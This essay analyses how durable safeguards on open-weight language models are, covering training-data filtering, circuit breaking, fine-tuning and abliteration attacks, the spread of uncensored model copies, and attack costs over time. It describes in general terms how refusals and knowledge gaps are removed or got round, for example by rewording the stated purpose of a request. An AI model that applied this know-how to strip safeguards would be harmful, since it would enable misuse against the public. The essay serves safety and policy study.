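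Adding circuit breaking to filtering was more useful, since it made the models harder to attack through prompts or by interfering with their internal activity. It also stopped them from using dangerous information in a document the user supplied, which filtering alone can't do. But every combination failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document.

Other developers may not get the same results. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss and has also done poorly on narrower scientific topics. They can't say why it failed for gpt-oss because companies rarely publish how they filtered or how much.

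### The dispute over the 10,000 steps

Rosati and colleagues attacked two of the same models, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. They first rewrote part of each model's weights in a way that changes how fast the model learns but not its answers. This takes a single pass through those weights and requires no data or training. Each attack then lasted 293 steps, with four multiple-choice questions per step. They repeated each attack three times with the questions in a different order and set aside 100 questions for testing.

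| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions | Typical steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting erased the filtered model's disadvantage and could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant. Part of filtering's apparent benefit in this test therefore came from how the weights happened to be arranged.

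On the 100 other questions, the filtered model's disadvantage shrank from about 15 points to 6. Six points is only six questions, though, and the results varied by several points between repetitions. Before any attack, O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at 52.8% on the full set of questions. By that rough comparison, the rewritten filtered model, at 54.0%, caught up with it in under 300 steps.

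If that were a fair measure of dangerous knowledge, it would put the durability of filtering at the same level as that of the best defences added after pretraining. There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Rosati and colleagues trained on quiz questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers. The quiz included the questions that models can answer from the options alone, which make up 32% of the set, so the attack may have taught the model to spot likely answers as well as biology. (Practice at multiple-choice tests in general doesn't seem to explain much: when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model nearly 99,000 questions on other subjects, its biology score rose by only 2 points.)

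The comparison between the models was also uneven. Rosati and colleagues sped up training for the filtered model but not for the unfiltered one, though an attacker could presumably speed up both. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how fast an attacker could train the filtered model than about whether filtering gives any advantage. They also used only plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, which adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and they note that other methods need their own analysis. Many attackers would use a method that scales the adjustments separately for each weight, and that method might respond to the rewriting differently.

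Rosati and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they have shown. Early on, they call the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning of how the weights are written. Later they limit the conclusion to their own runs and training budget, and say that filtering can still be useful. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence much better. They have shown that 10,000 steps isn't a guaranteed minimum, but they haven't shown that filtering fails in a long attack with scientific papers.

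A decisive experiment would repeat the 10,000-step attack on both models after rewriting each to learn as fast as possible. It would use several training methods and leave out questions that models can answer by guessing. A university laboratory would easily have enough computing power to run it. Until someone does, developers who rely on filtering should treat resistance to 10,000 steps as a promising result against one family of attacks.

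### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. TAR's had 8 billion and the filtered models had 6.9 billion, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size and leave the effect of scale to future work. An earlier study they mention also found resistance in models trained on filtered data, but those models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks lasted no more than 500 steps. For refusal, *TamperBench*'s early tests on two larger models found little difference.

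Filtering could be less effective at larger scales. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might pick up dangerous knowledge from the few documents that a filter misses. Leading developers also train on trillions of tokens, compared with 550 billion here, and a filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents will let more of them through as the dataset grows. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Scale could explain why filtering failed in gpt-oss, but a poor filter would explain it just as well.

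The other possibility is that a larger model relearns the missing subject faster because it knows more about everything else. In an experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a very small language model trained on ordinary text, but not on sorting news articles by topic, learned to tell world news from business news in about 75 steps. A copy with random weights still hadn't learned to do this after 1,000 steps. Virology is much harder than sorting news, but a model that already understands chemistry, cell biology and laboratory methods has less left to learn.

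However, each training step takes more compute on a larger model, and an attacker may need many chips just to hold the model in memory. If a model ten times as large relearned the subject in a tenth of the steps, recovery would take about as much compute as for the small model, even though durability measured in steps had fallen by 90%. Experiments would have to show which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between models that refuse and models that lack the knowledge, because an attacker who only has to undo refusal doesn't need to teach the model anything.

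## Is it enough to stop low-skill actors?

A safeguard that stops only unskilled or impatient people can do a lot of good if each of them has to get past it alone. With open-weight models they usually don't have to, because someone more capable can remove the safeguard and post the modified model for everyone. Stopping low-skill actors is therefore a reasonable goal only when skilled people have little reason to remove the safeguard and publish the result. That isn't the case for ordinary refusal training, but it might be for filtering specialised biology out of the training data.

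### A distribution of attack budgets

People who would misuse a model vary in skill, money and patience. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. With their time and expertise converted into dollars, 700 would spend up to $20, another 250 up to $500, another 45 up to $20,000, and the last five much more. A safeguard with a recovery cost of $1,000 would stop 950 of them, and raising that cost to $25,000 would stop only 45 more.

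In general, if $F(c)$ is the share of would-be misusers whose attack budget is below $c$, a safeguard with recovery cost $c$ excludes $F(c)$ of them. The figures above are only an illustration, but most real would-be misusers probably also have budgets near the low end. If so, the first small increase in recovery cost excludes more people than any later one, which is the best argument for modest safeguards.

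Safeguards that stop 95% of the people who would misuse a model don't necessarily prevent 95% of the harm. They might come close for fraud or harassment, where much of the damage comes from the number of offenders. For a biological attack, the five best-funded people in a thousand could matter more than the other 995, because they are more likely to have a laboratory and know how to use it.

### One publisher is enough

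The calculation so far assumes that everyone breaks the safeguard for themselves. Let $d$ be the cost of finding, downloading and running a copy that somebody else has altered. Once such a copy exists, each person pays the lower of $c$ and $d$, so the excluded share is $F(\min(c, d))$ instead of $F(c)$. If $d$ is $10, the safeguard in the example may stop almost nobody, even though it is as hard to break as before.

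The budget that matters is then that of the most capable person who is willing to publish, and this person need not want to hurt anyone. Suppose $n$ people are able to break the safeguard, and each has an independent probability $p$ of doing so and posting the result. The probability that at least one altered copy appears is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1,000 people are capable of breaking a safeguard and each has a 1% chance of publishing, publication is practically certain. A harder safeguard that defeats 90% of the 1,000 leaves 100 people, and the probability is still 63%. The safeguard has to defeat 99%, leaving ten people, before the probability falls to about 10%. Real publishers aren't independent, because they learn from each other. One person who shares a working method can add hundreds of capable people overnight.

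One critic of early tamper-resistant safeguards objected that their makers had tested them against fine-tuning with a single pass through 10,000 examples, which is tiny compared with pretraining. The critic suggested assuming an attack budget of at least $1 million, and maybe much more, if the concern is the open-source community unlocking a model. For a state or a large terrorist group, the critic suggested assuming 1–10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, or $3 million to $30 million for a $300 million model. The critic saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for anyone that well funded.

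A researcher who builds these safeguards conceded that they would do nothing against groups rich enough to train their own model, but thought stopping everyone else was still worthwhile. The researcher also imagined a future in which governments can detect large training runs. A safeguard that cost nearly as much to break as a new model costs to train would then be valuable, because attackers who trained their own model to avoid it would be noticed.

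These budgets are guesses, but existing safeguards fall so far short of them that more exact figures would hardly change the conclusion. Even at the highest estimate of about $204 a run, $1 million would pay for roughly 4,900 repetitions of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack. It would also cover the tens of thousands of dollars that they think good training data might cost. No single hobbyist needs $1 million, because a community can contribute the equivalent in unpaid work, with one person finding a method, another writing software for it and a third posting the results.

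### The supply of altered copies

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) looked for models uncensored by any method and found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026 by at least 1,055 producers. Other people had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, which run on less powerful computers.

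Such totals depend heavily on what the researchers count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counted 11,598 a year earlier. But the most downloaded model on its list, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base checkpoint that had no trained refusals to remove. One alteration can also appear as several entries on Hugging Face.

For a developer protecting one model, it matters more whether any altered copy of that model exists. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that other people had already published altered copies of nine of the ten models it studied. The researchers then posted altered versions of the tenth, behind a request form that grants access automatically.

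Copies of a model without its safeguards can appear very quickly. Reporters at the Financial Times, working with the AI safety company Alice, used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said in their story, which ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Those are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads.

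The tool seems to have greatly increased the supply. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. This corresponds to a rise in $n$ in the formula above.

Better refusal training alone doesn't appear to make safeguards harder to remove. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test in which Alice, the company Orr co-founded, abliterated six models and gave them 110 dangerous prompts. The altered models complied with 96–100% of the prompts, even though one of the original models had refused them all. Alice has an interest in alarming results because it sells AI security services, but *TamperBench* also found no consistent benefit from ordinary safety training.

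Taking copies down is difficult because so many people hold them. 10a Labs found that others had repackaged each altered original 2.4 times on average, usually under different accounts and sometimes on other sites. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed models, so removing a producer's page leaves most of the copies in place. Redistribution is more concentrated, and three accounts were responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. But when the second largest of these, which held 936, disappeared from Hugging Face, it removed only 11% of the total.

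### Running an altered model, or renting one

An altered model is only useful to someone who can run it. Small models run on a laptop, and 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' survey had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The most capable open-weight models are far larger, so some low-skill actors still can't run the models that could help them most, even after someone has removed the safeguards.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is a good example. In Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, researchers at Anthropic report that it can build working cyberattacks from start to finish. They also made an abliterated version. On three public tests its refusal rate dropped from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of capability, as Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than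 China*, relates. The computing cost about $4,400, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish news report, which adds that people were already sharing other altered versions online. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private.)

A recovery cost of $4,400 would exclude 95% of the people in the example above if each had to pay it. Once altered versions are circulating, they have to pay only for the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. The Combating Terrorism Center calls this a logistics barrier, which disappears once someone with the right machines offers the altered model as a service.

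Some companies now sell access to models with safeguards removed. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards on 31 August 2026, the same month that Z.ai released the original (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Customers can use it through a web browser. Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned an altered model from a well-known producer and, according to 10a Labs, sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million tokens of input, or about 750,000 words. Such sales make the cost $d$ very small, even for a model too large for any home computer.

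A company that rents out access to a model can choose to apply some of the outside controls that people avoid by running a private copy. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* says the startup lets customers set up their own moderation and is working on preventing violence, but hasn't yet introduced robust identity checks. The startup's co-founder argues that cybersecurity defenders need models that will imitate attackers.

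### AI help with tampering

Removing a safeguard also takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told WXXI News that it once took a senior data scientist, and that now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that it is "much easier for the average person".

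Much of this change comes from packaged software, but AI assistants could take it further. An assistant can help an attacker write fine-tuning code, fix errors, choose settings and notice when a run has gone wrong. If it refuses, the attacker can ask a model that has been altered to comply. Whether the attacker succeeds then depends less on their expertise and more on their money, and they may not need much.

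Evidence from hacking gives an idea of how little money and human effort it might take to remove a safeguard with AI help. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known software flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. Removing a safeguard is a different task, but it also involves a long series of technical attempts that software can check.

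But the people who did it in 20 minutes were professional security researchers, and a novice might have failed in that time. DonanımHaber reports that the Anthropic researchers who abliterated GLM-5.3 had no earlier experience with the method, but they work at a leading AI company. These results show that experts in neighbouring fields can now tamper with large models with little effort. That increases the number of people who can publish tampered models, even if most low-skill people still couldn't do the tampering themselves.

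### Where a modest barrier still holds

Sharing defeats a safeguard only if people can find the altered copy and want to use it, and convenience seems to matter a great deal. 10a Labs also found that new applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began several months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of altered models. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that 43% of the applications mention and that has its own catalogue of easily installed models. The timing is only suggestive, but if people who write software choose whatever is easiest to install, less skilled people probably do too. Hosting sites could therefore prevent some less skilled people from using altered models by removing them from the convenient catalogues, even if determined people can find copies elsewhere.

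People may also distrust an altered model from a stranger, since it could work badly or contain something hidden. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and a novice would struggle to notice. This distrust is probably a weak deterrent for popular models, because thousands of earlier users have left comments and ratings. It would be a stronger deterrent for a rare copy that supposedly restores expert knowledge, because few users could vouch for it.

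Someone who has to work in secret may not want to ask for help on a forum, rent computing power or pay for a hosted model that keeps records. But downloading a small altered model attracts little attention when millions of other people do the same. The need for secrecy mostly limits misuse of the largest models, which few people can run at home.

A modest barrier is more useful against impulsive misuse. If a model refuses a furious teenager, he has to learn that altered models exist, find one and install it, and he may have calmed down by then. But the refusal has to hold when he rewords the request slightly. The Combating Terrorism Center published a pilot test of 27 models in which compliance rose from 17% to 42% when only the stated reason for a request changed, from an openly harmful purpose to research. And many people who drift towards violence do so over months of conversation, so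 an obstacle that takes an evening to overcome will do little to stop them.

Safeguards work best against low-skill actors when the model never learned the specialised knowledge they need, because abliteration can't supply it. A publisher would have to train the model on that knowledge, and the people who publish altered models today have little reason to. Many want a model that doesn't lecture them or refuse harmless requests. Weidmann told WXXI News that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 37% were general chatbots, the largest group, followed by cybersecurity and document-processing tools at 16% each. Very few users of these applications would notice that a model lacked knowledge about enhancing viruses.

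A broad refusal policy therefore turns many honest and technically capable people against it, whereas the narrow gap in knowledge left by filtering annoys very few. Filtering mainly reduces $p$, the chance that a capable person publishes. If $p$ falls from 1% to 0.01%, the probability that any of 1,000 capable people publishes a recovered version is about 10%, the same as if $p$ had stayed at 1% and the safeguard had stopped 99% of them.

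That advantage could disappear by accident. A group working on vaccines might fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers and publish it for other scientists. That model would then be as easy to copy as any other. A coarse filter makes this more likely because more legitimate researchers would want to restore what it removed.

### How much novices gain from a model

Even a perfect barrier against low-skill actors prevents only the harm that a model would have helped them do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much help novices get in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus was a harmless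 kind used in gene therapy.)

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore roughly shows the most that a perfect safeguard on similar models could have achieved against people like these.

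Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even that could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

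The pooled estimate for the three central tasks was that novices with AI succeeded 1.32 times as often as those without it. Applied to the 6.6% success rate without AI, that ratio would mean about 87 successes per 1,000 novices instead of 66. The plausible range is 46 to 155, so the trial is consistent with anything from AI slightly reducing successes to more than doubling them.

The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so some of them might have finished if they had had more time.

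The models' mistakes may partly explain why they didn't help more. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Both groups also rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial's conditions were easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. But they could work only in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, whereas a determined person could keep going for a year. Models have also improved since the trial. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months, as the *Singapore Consensus* estimates, they should have caught up with the trial's models by the summer of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against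 treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

On this evidence, a safeguard that stopped only complete novices would have prevented few biological attacks in 2025. People with some laboratory training can probably benefit more from a model because they can spot its mistakes, but they may also be better able to get past the safeguard. Hacking, fraud and extremist propaganda require no laboratory, so a model can do much more of the work for a novice. Stopping low-skill actors would be more valuable for these uses, but altered models that will help with them are already easy to get.

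## How long would a delay have to last?

A safeguard that attackers will eventually break can still be useful if it holds until people have built other defences. It has to last as long as the slowest important defence takes to build, which may be months for a software fix and many years for a new kind of vaccine. Today's safeguards provide no such delay against an attacker with $10,000 to spend on computing. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, they would have to improve by much more than is needed to provide that delay at today's prices.

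### Two ways for a delay to end

A delay can end when somebody removes the safeguard and publishes the result. For ordinary refusal training, this can happen within hours. Weidmann claims to have stripped Gemma 4's in 90 minutes. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing, but according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the AI news site Transformer, hundreds of abliterated versions, modified to stop refusing requests, have appeared since its release. These cases are poor evidence about filtering training data, because abliteration can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

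A delay can also end without anyone publishing anything, because removal becomes cheap enough for attackers to do it themselves. Suppose recovery costs $C_0$ today and the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years it is $C_0 / r^t$. An attacker with a budget of $B$ can't afford it until the protection period $T$ is over:

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0 / B)}{\ln r}$$

The 10,000-step attack on models with filtered training data costs an estimated $200, so someone with $10,000 can already afford it. Someone with $20 would have to wait 6.8 years if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 1.6 years if they fall by a factor of 4.2 a year.

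For people willing to use a shared copy, the delay ends when the first of these two events happens. The protection period alone is the right measure only if nobody publishes a copy, which is most plausible for specialised knowledge that few hobbyists want. Even then, the cost of an attack may not fall smoothly. Discovering an attack that is ten times cheaper would remove 6.8 years of protection at the slower rate, or 1.6 years at the faster one, as soon as attackers learned about it.

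### Three years against a $10,000 budget

The same formula gives the recovery cost a safeguard needs today in order to last for a chosen time:

$$C_0 \ge B \times r^{T}$$

The factor of 1.4 reflects only cheaper hardware. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. The factor of 4.2 also includes better algorithms. A widely used estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is that the computation needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, and 3 × 1.4 is 4.2.

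Pilz and colleagues also give an example that supports the faster rate. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

For three years of protection against a $10,000 budget, the required cost today is

$$\$10{,}000 \times 1.4^3 \approx \$27{,}000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \$10{,}000 \times 4.2^3 \approx \$740{,}000.$$

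At the slower rate, a safeguard that costs $200 to break would have to become about 140 times as expensive to break, and at the faster rate, 3,700 times.

A budget of $10,000 is also rather low for the attackers who cause the most concern. That computing bill may not deter someone who can afford to make a pathogen in a laboratory. Raising the budget to $100,000 multiplies both figures by ten.

The falling cost of training a new model also limits how long any safeguard can delay attackers. Suppose a model cost $10 million in computing to train. At the faster rate, the computing for an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 after 3.2 years and less than $10,000 after 4.8 years. Even a perfect safeguard would therefore delay an attacker with $10,000 for less than five years, ignoring the skill and data that training requires. At the slower rate, the delay would be about 20 years. The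 real limit may be lower, because an attacker usually wants the model's knowledge of one dangerous subject and doesn't need to reproduce the rest.

### Could larger models close the gap?

The $200 estimate is for models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may cost more to attack. A simple way to express this is

$$C = C_0 \times \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where $N_0$ is 7 billion parameters, $C_0$ is the recovery cost at that size, and $C$ is the cost for a model with $N$ parameters. The exponent $k$ describes how quickly the cost grows with size. If $k$ is 0, size makes no difference. If it is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack, and if it is 2, a hundred times as much.

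Setting $C$ to the required $27,000 or $740,000 and solving for $k$ gives the growth that a three-year delay would need:

| Model size | Cost to break at 7 billion parameters | $k$ needed if costs fall 1.4× a year | $k$ needed if costs fall 4.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | $200 | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| 70 billion | $10,000 | 0.44 | 1.87 |
| 700 billion | $200 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| 700 billion | $10,000 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

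A value of 1 for $k$ is a natural starting guess because it assumes that an attack takes the same number of tokens at any model size. A higher value would mean that attacks on larger models take more tokens, which seems unlikely if larger models relearn faster. This is guesswork, since nobody appears to have published a measurement of $k$ for any safeguard.

Increasing model size alone probably won't make a safeguard last long enough. If a safeguard costs $200 to break at 7 billion parameters, every case in the table needs a $k$ above 1. With $k$ equal to 1, it would cost $20,000 to break at 700 billion parameters, and an attacker with $10,000 would have to wait about two years at the slower rate or six months at the faster one. If it costs $10,000 to break at 7 billion parameters, three of the four cases need a $k$ below 1, so a fifty-fold improvement in the safeguard itself would make the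 problem far more manageable.

It also can't protect small, dangerous models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3. They also point out that specialised biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

### Newer estimates of falling costs

Several estimates put the improvement in algorithms at threefold to fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: an estimate that the required computation halves about every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a study of open models that found about threefold. More recent work suggests that the rate could be much higher, though the uncertainty is enormous.

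*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. It then estimates how much capability extra computation adds by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the training method stays the same within each family. It attributes the rest of the progress among leading models to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. But one Llama family implied fourfold and another twentyfold, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

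*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a more direct approach, tracking the smallest amount of computation that had so far been enough to reach each level of capability. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the levels. The author expected it to fall about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

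The individual results vary widely. The training compute needed to reach one level of capability fell by about half in a year, while for another it fell nearly 30,000-fold. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic blamed two unusually inefficient models for the high average. The author removed them and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and partly because newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing when people use them, which training compute doesn't include. Both agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of catching up.

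Catching up matters here because an attacker wants a fixed capability that somebody else has usually reached already. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithms may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs.

With cheaper hardware included, the estimates give very different requirements for holding off a $10,000 attacker:

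| Yearly algorithmic progress | Total yearly fall in cost | Needed today for 1 year | For 3 years | For 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4× | $14,000 | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| 3× | 4.2× | $42,000 | $740,000 | $13 million |
| 6×, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 8.4× | $84,000 | $5.9 million | $420 million |
| 20×, the MIRI author's expectation | 28× | $280,000 | $220 million | $170 billion |

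The last figure is far more than anyone has to spend on developing a leading model, so if costs really fall that fast, no safeguard could provide a five-year delay.

### Do these trends apply to fine-tuning?

All these estimates of algorithmic progress concern the cost of making a new model as capable as an older one. A developer who starts afresh can choose a better design and better training data, but an attacker who fine-tunes a particular model can't change how it was pretrained. The attacker benefits fully from cheaper chips, because the attack still takes the same number of operations and each one costs less. Better designs for new models don't help the attacker, and better training methods help only if they also work for fine-tuning.

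There is some evidence that progress has been slower for small training runs, which would include almost all fine-tuning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many improvements help mainly at large scale, so the biggest developers gain the most from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as established. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found such effects negligible, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test for them. Fine-tuning a large model also differs from training a small one from scratch, so even strong evidence about small training runs might not apply to it.

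The source of the progress matters too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data. Better data would help an attacker only if the data on the dangerous subject had improved.

Computing may also be the smaller part of the attacker's costs. If good fine-tuning data and expert time cost $30,000 and computing costs $200, falling hardware prices would save the attacker only about $127 over three years. How long the safeguard protects the model would then depend on how fast the price of data and expertise falls, which nobody has measured. That price could fall suddenly if someone shares a finished dataset publicly or an AI assistant becomes good enough to assemble one.

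So the faster rates are best for estimating when an attacker could train a replacement model. For breaking a particular safeguard, one can rely only on the part of the decline that comes from hardware prices. I would treat $27,000 as the minimum for a three-year delay, and $740,000 as a cautious target that allows for some better attacks.

### What the time would buy

Pilz and colleagues describe how falling costs let more people train a model of a given quality and let the richest developers train better models than before. Those developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else acquires them later. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a "critical period" for building defences. Publishing a model's weights normally ends that period at once. A durable safeguard would let a developer publish the model while withholding the dangerous capability for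 a while longer.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't keep a fixed capability out of circulation forever, because it keeps getting cheaper, so they would have to watch ever smaller groups and eventually individuals. She thinks they should expect the capability to spread and use the time before it does to adapt. They can lengthen that time by slowing the spread somewhat or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

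*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible preparations by when they reduce harm. Some, such as restricting access to the necessary materials, make an attack harder or riskier to attempt. Others make an attempt less likely to succeed, and a third group limits the damage afterwards. None of them requires control over the model. They can also spare honest users some restrictions, because a society with better defences could tolerate models that know more virology.

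### How long the defences take

Toner lists many defences but gives no timetable for them, and she stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Past experience gives at least a rough idea of how long they would take.

A year's delay might be enough for well-maintained software, but probably not for critical infrastructure. Software companies can often fix a known flaw within days or weeks, but getting everyone to install the fix takes much longer. When the WannaCry attack struck in May 2017, many organisations, including British hospitals, hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Power companies and hospitals often run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. Toner therefore suggests helping them to rework their security, building the best available models into defensive software before attackers have similar ones, and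 planning how to recover from a major attack.

Screening DNA orders is slow to put in place for a different reason. Suppliers can already compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, so the main task is to get every supplier to do it. Toner's example is the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The lists also need constant updating. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and that efforts to extend them could quickly fall behind. Screening could therefore be in place within a few years and still need replacing.

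How long a vaccine takes depends on whether the threat is already known. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but that speed relied on many years of earlier research, and much of the world waited considerably longer for doses. Toner also proposes work on a universal flu vaccine and on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Researchers have pursued both for decades, so nobody can count on having either by the end of a three-year delay. Stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring are more predictable because they depend mainly on money and organisation.

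A three-year delay could therefore make a real difference to equipment, monitoring and perhaps screening, but contribute little to a universal vaccine. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, extending the delay to five years would raise the required recovery cost from $740,000 to $13 million. It makes more sense to base the delay on a realistic completion date for a particular defence than to choose a round number of years.

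### Copies that outlast the delay

Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so someone can keep today's model until breaking its safeguard becomes affordable. The dangerous capability therefore becomes available eventually.

That matters less if the delay has served its purpose. For instance, once hospitals have updated their software, a model that can exploit the old flaws is much less useful against them. A temporary safeguard can therefore have a permanent benefit if the defences built in the meantime keep working.

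The benefit of a delay is less clear where attackers have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may be such a field, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In that case, a delay mostly postpones the danger. Three years with fewer attacks would still be worth something, but much less than a lasting defence.

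Defenders may also not know when the delay has ended, because an attacker who restores a capability on a private computer has no reason to announce it. Governments would therefore have to finish their preparations by the earliest date the delay could plausibly end, which may be years before the central estimate.

### Defences that nobody builds

Toner accepts that the time available may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, especially if several new threats arrive at once. A safeguard could also make officials less worried and therefore slower to act. If nobody uses the time, the developer will have accepted the safeguard's drawbacks for little more than a delay.

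The best response is to start preparing before the model is public. Toner cites OpenAI's safety report on Deep Research, a closed research tool, in which OpenAI described its models as close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concludes that the adaptation period has already begun. Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers share such findings with governments and use their strongest models to help defenders.

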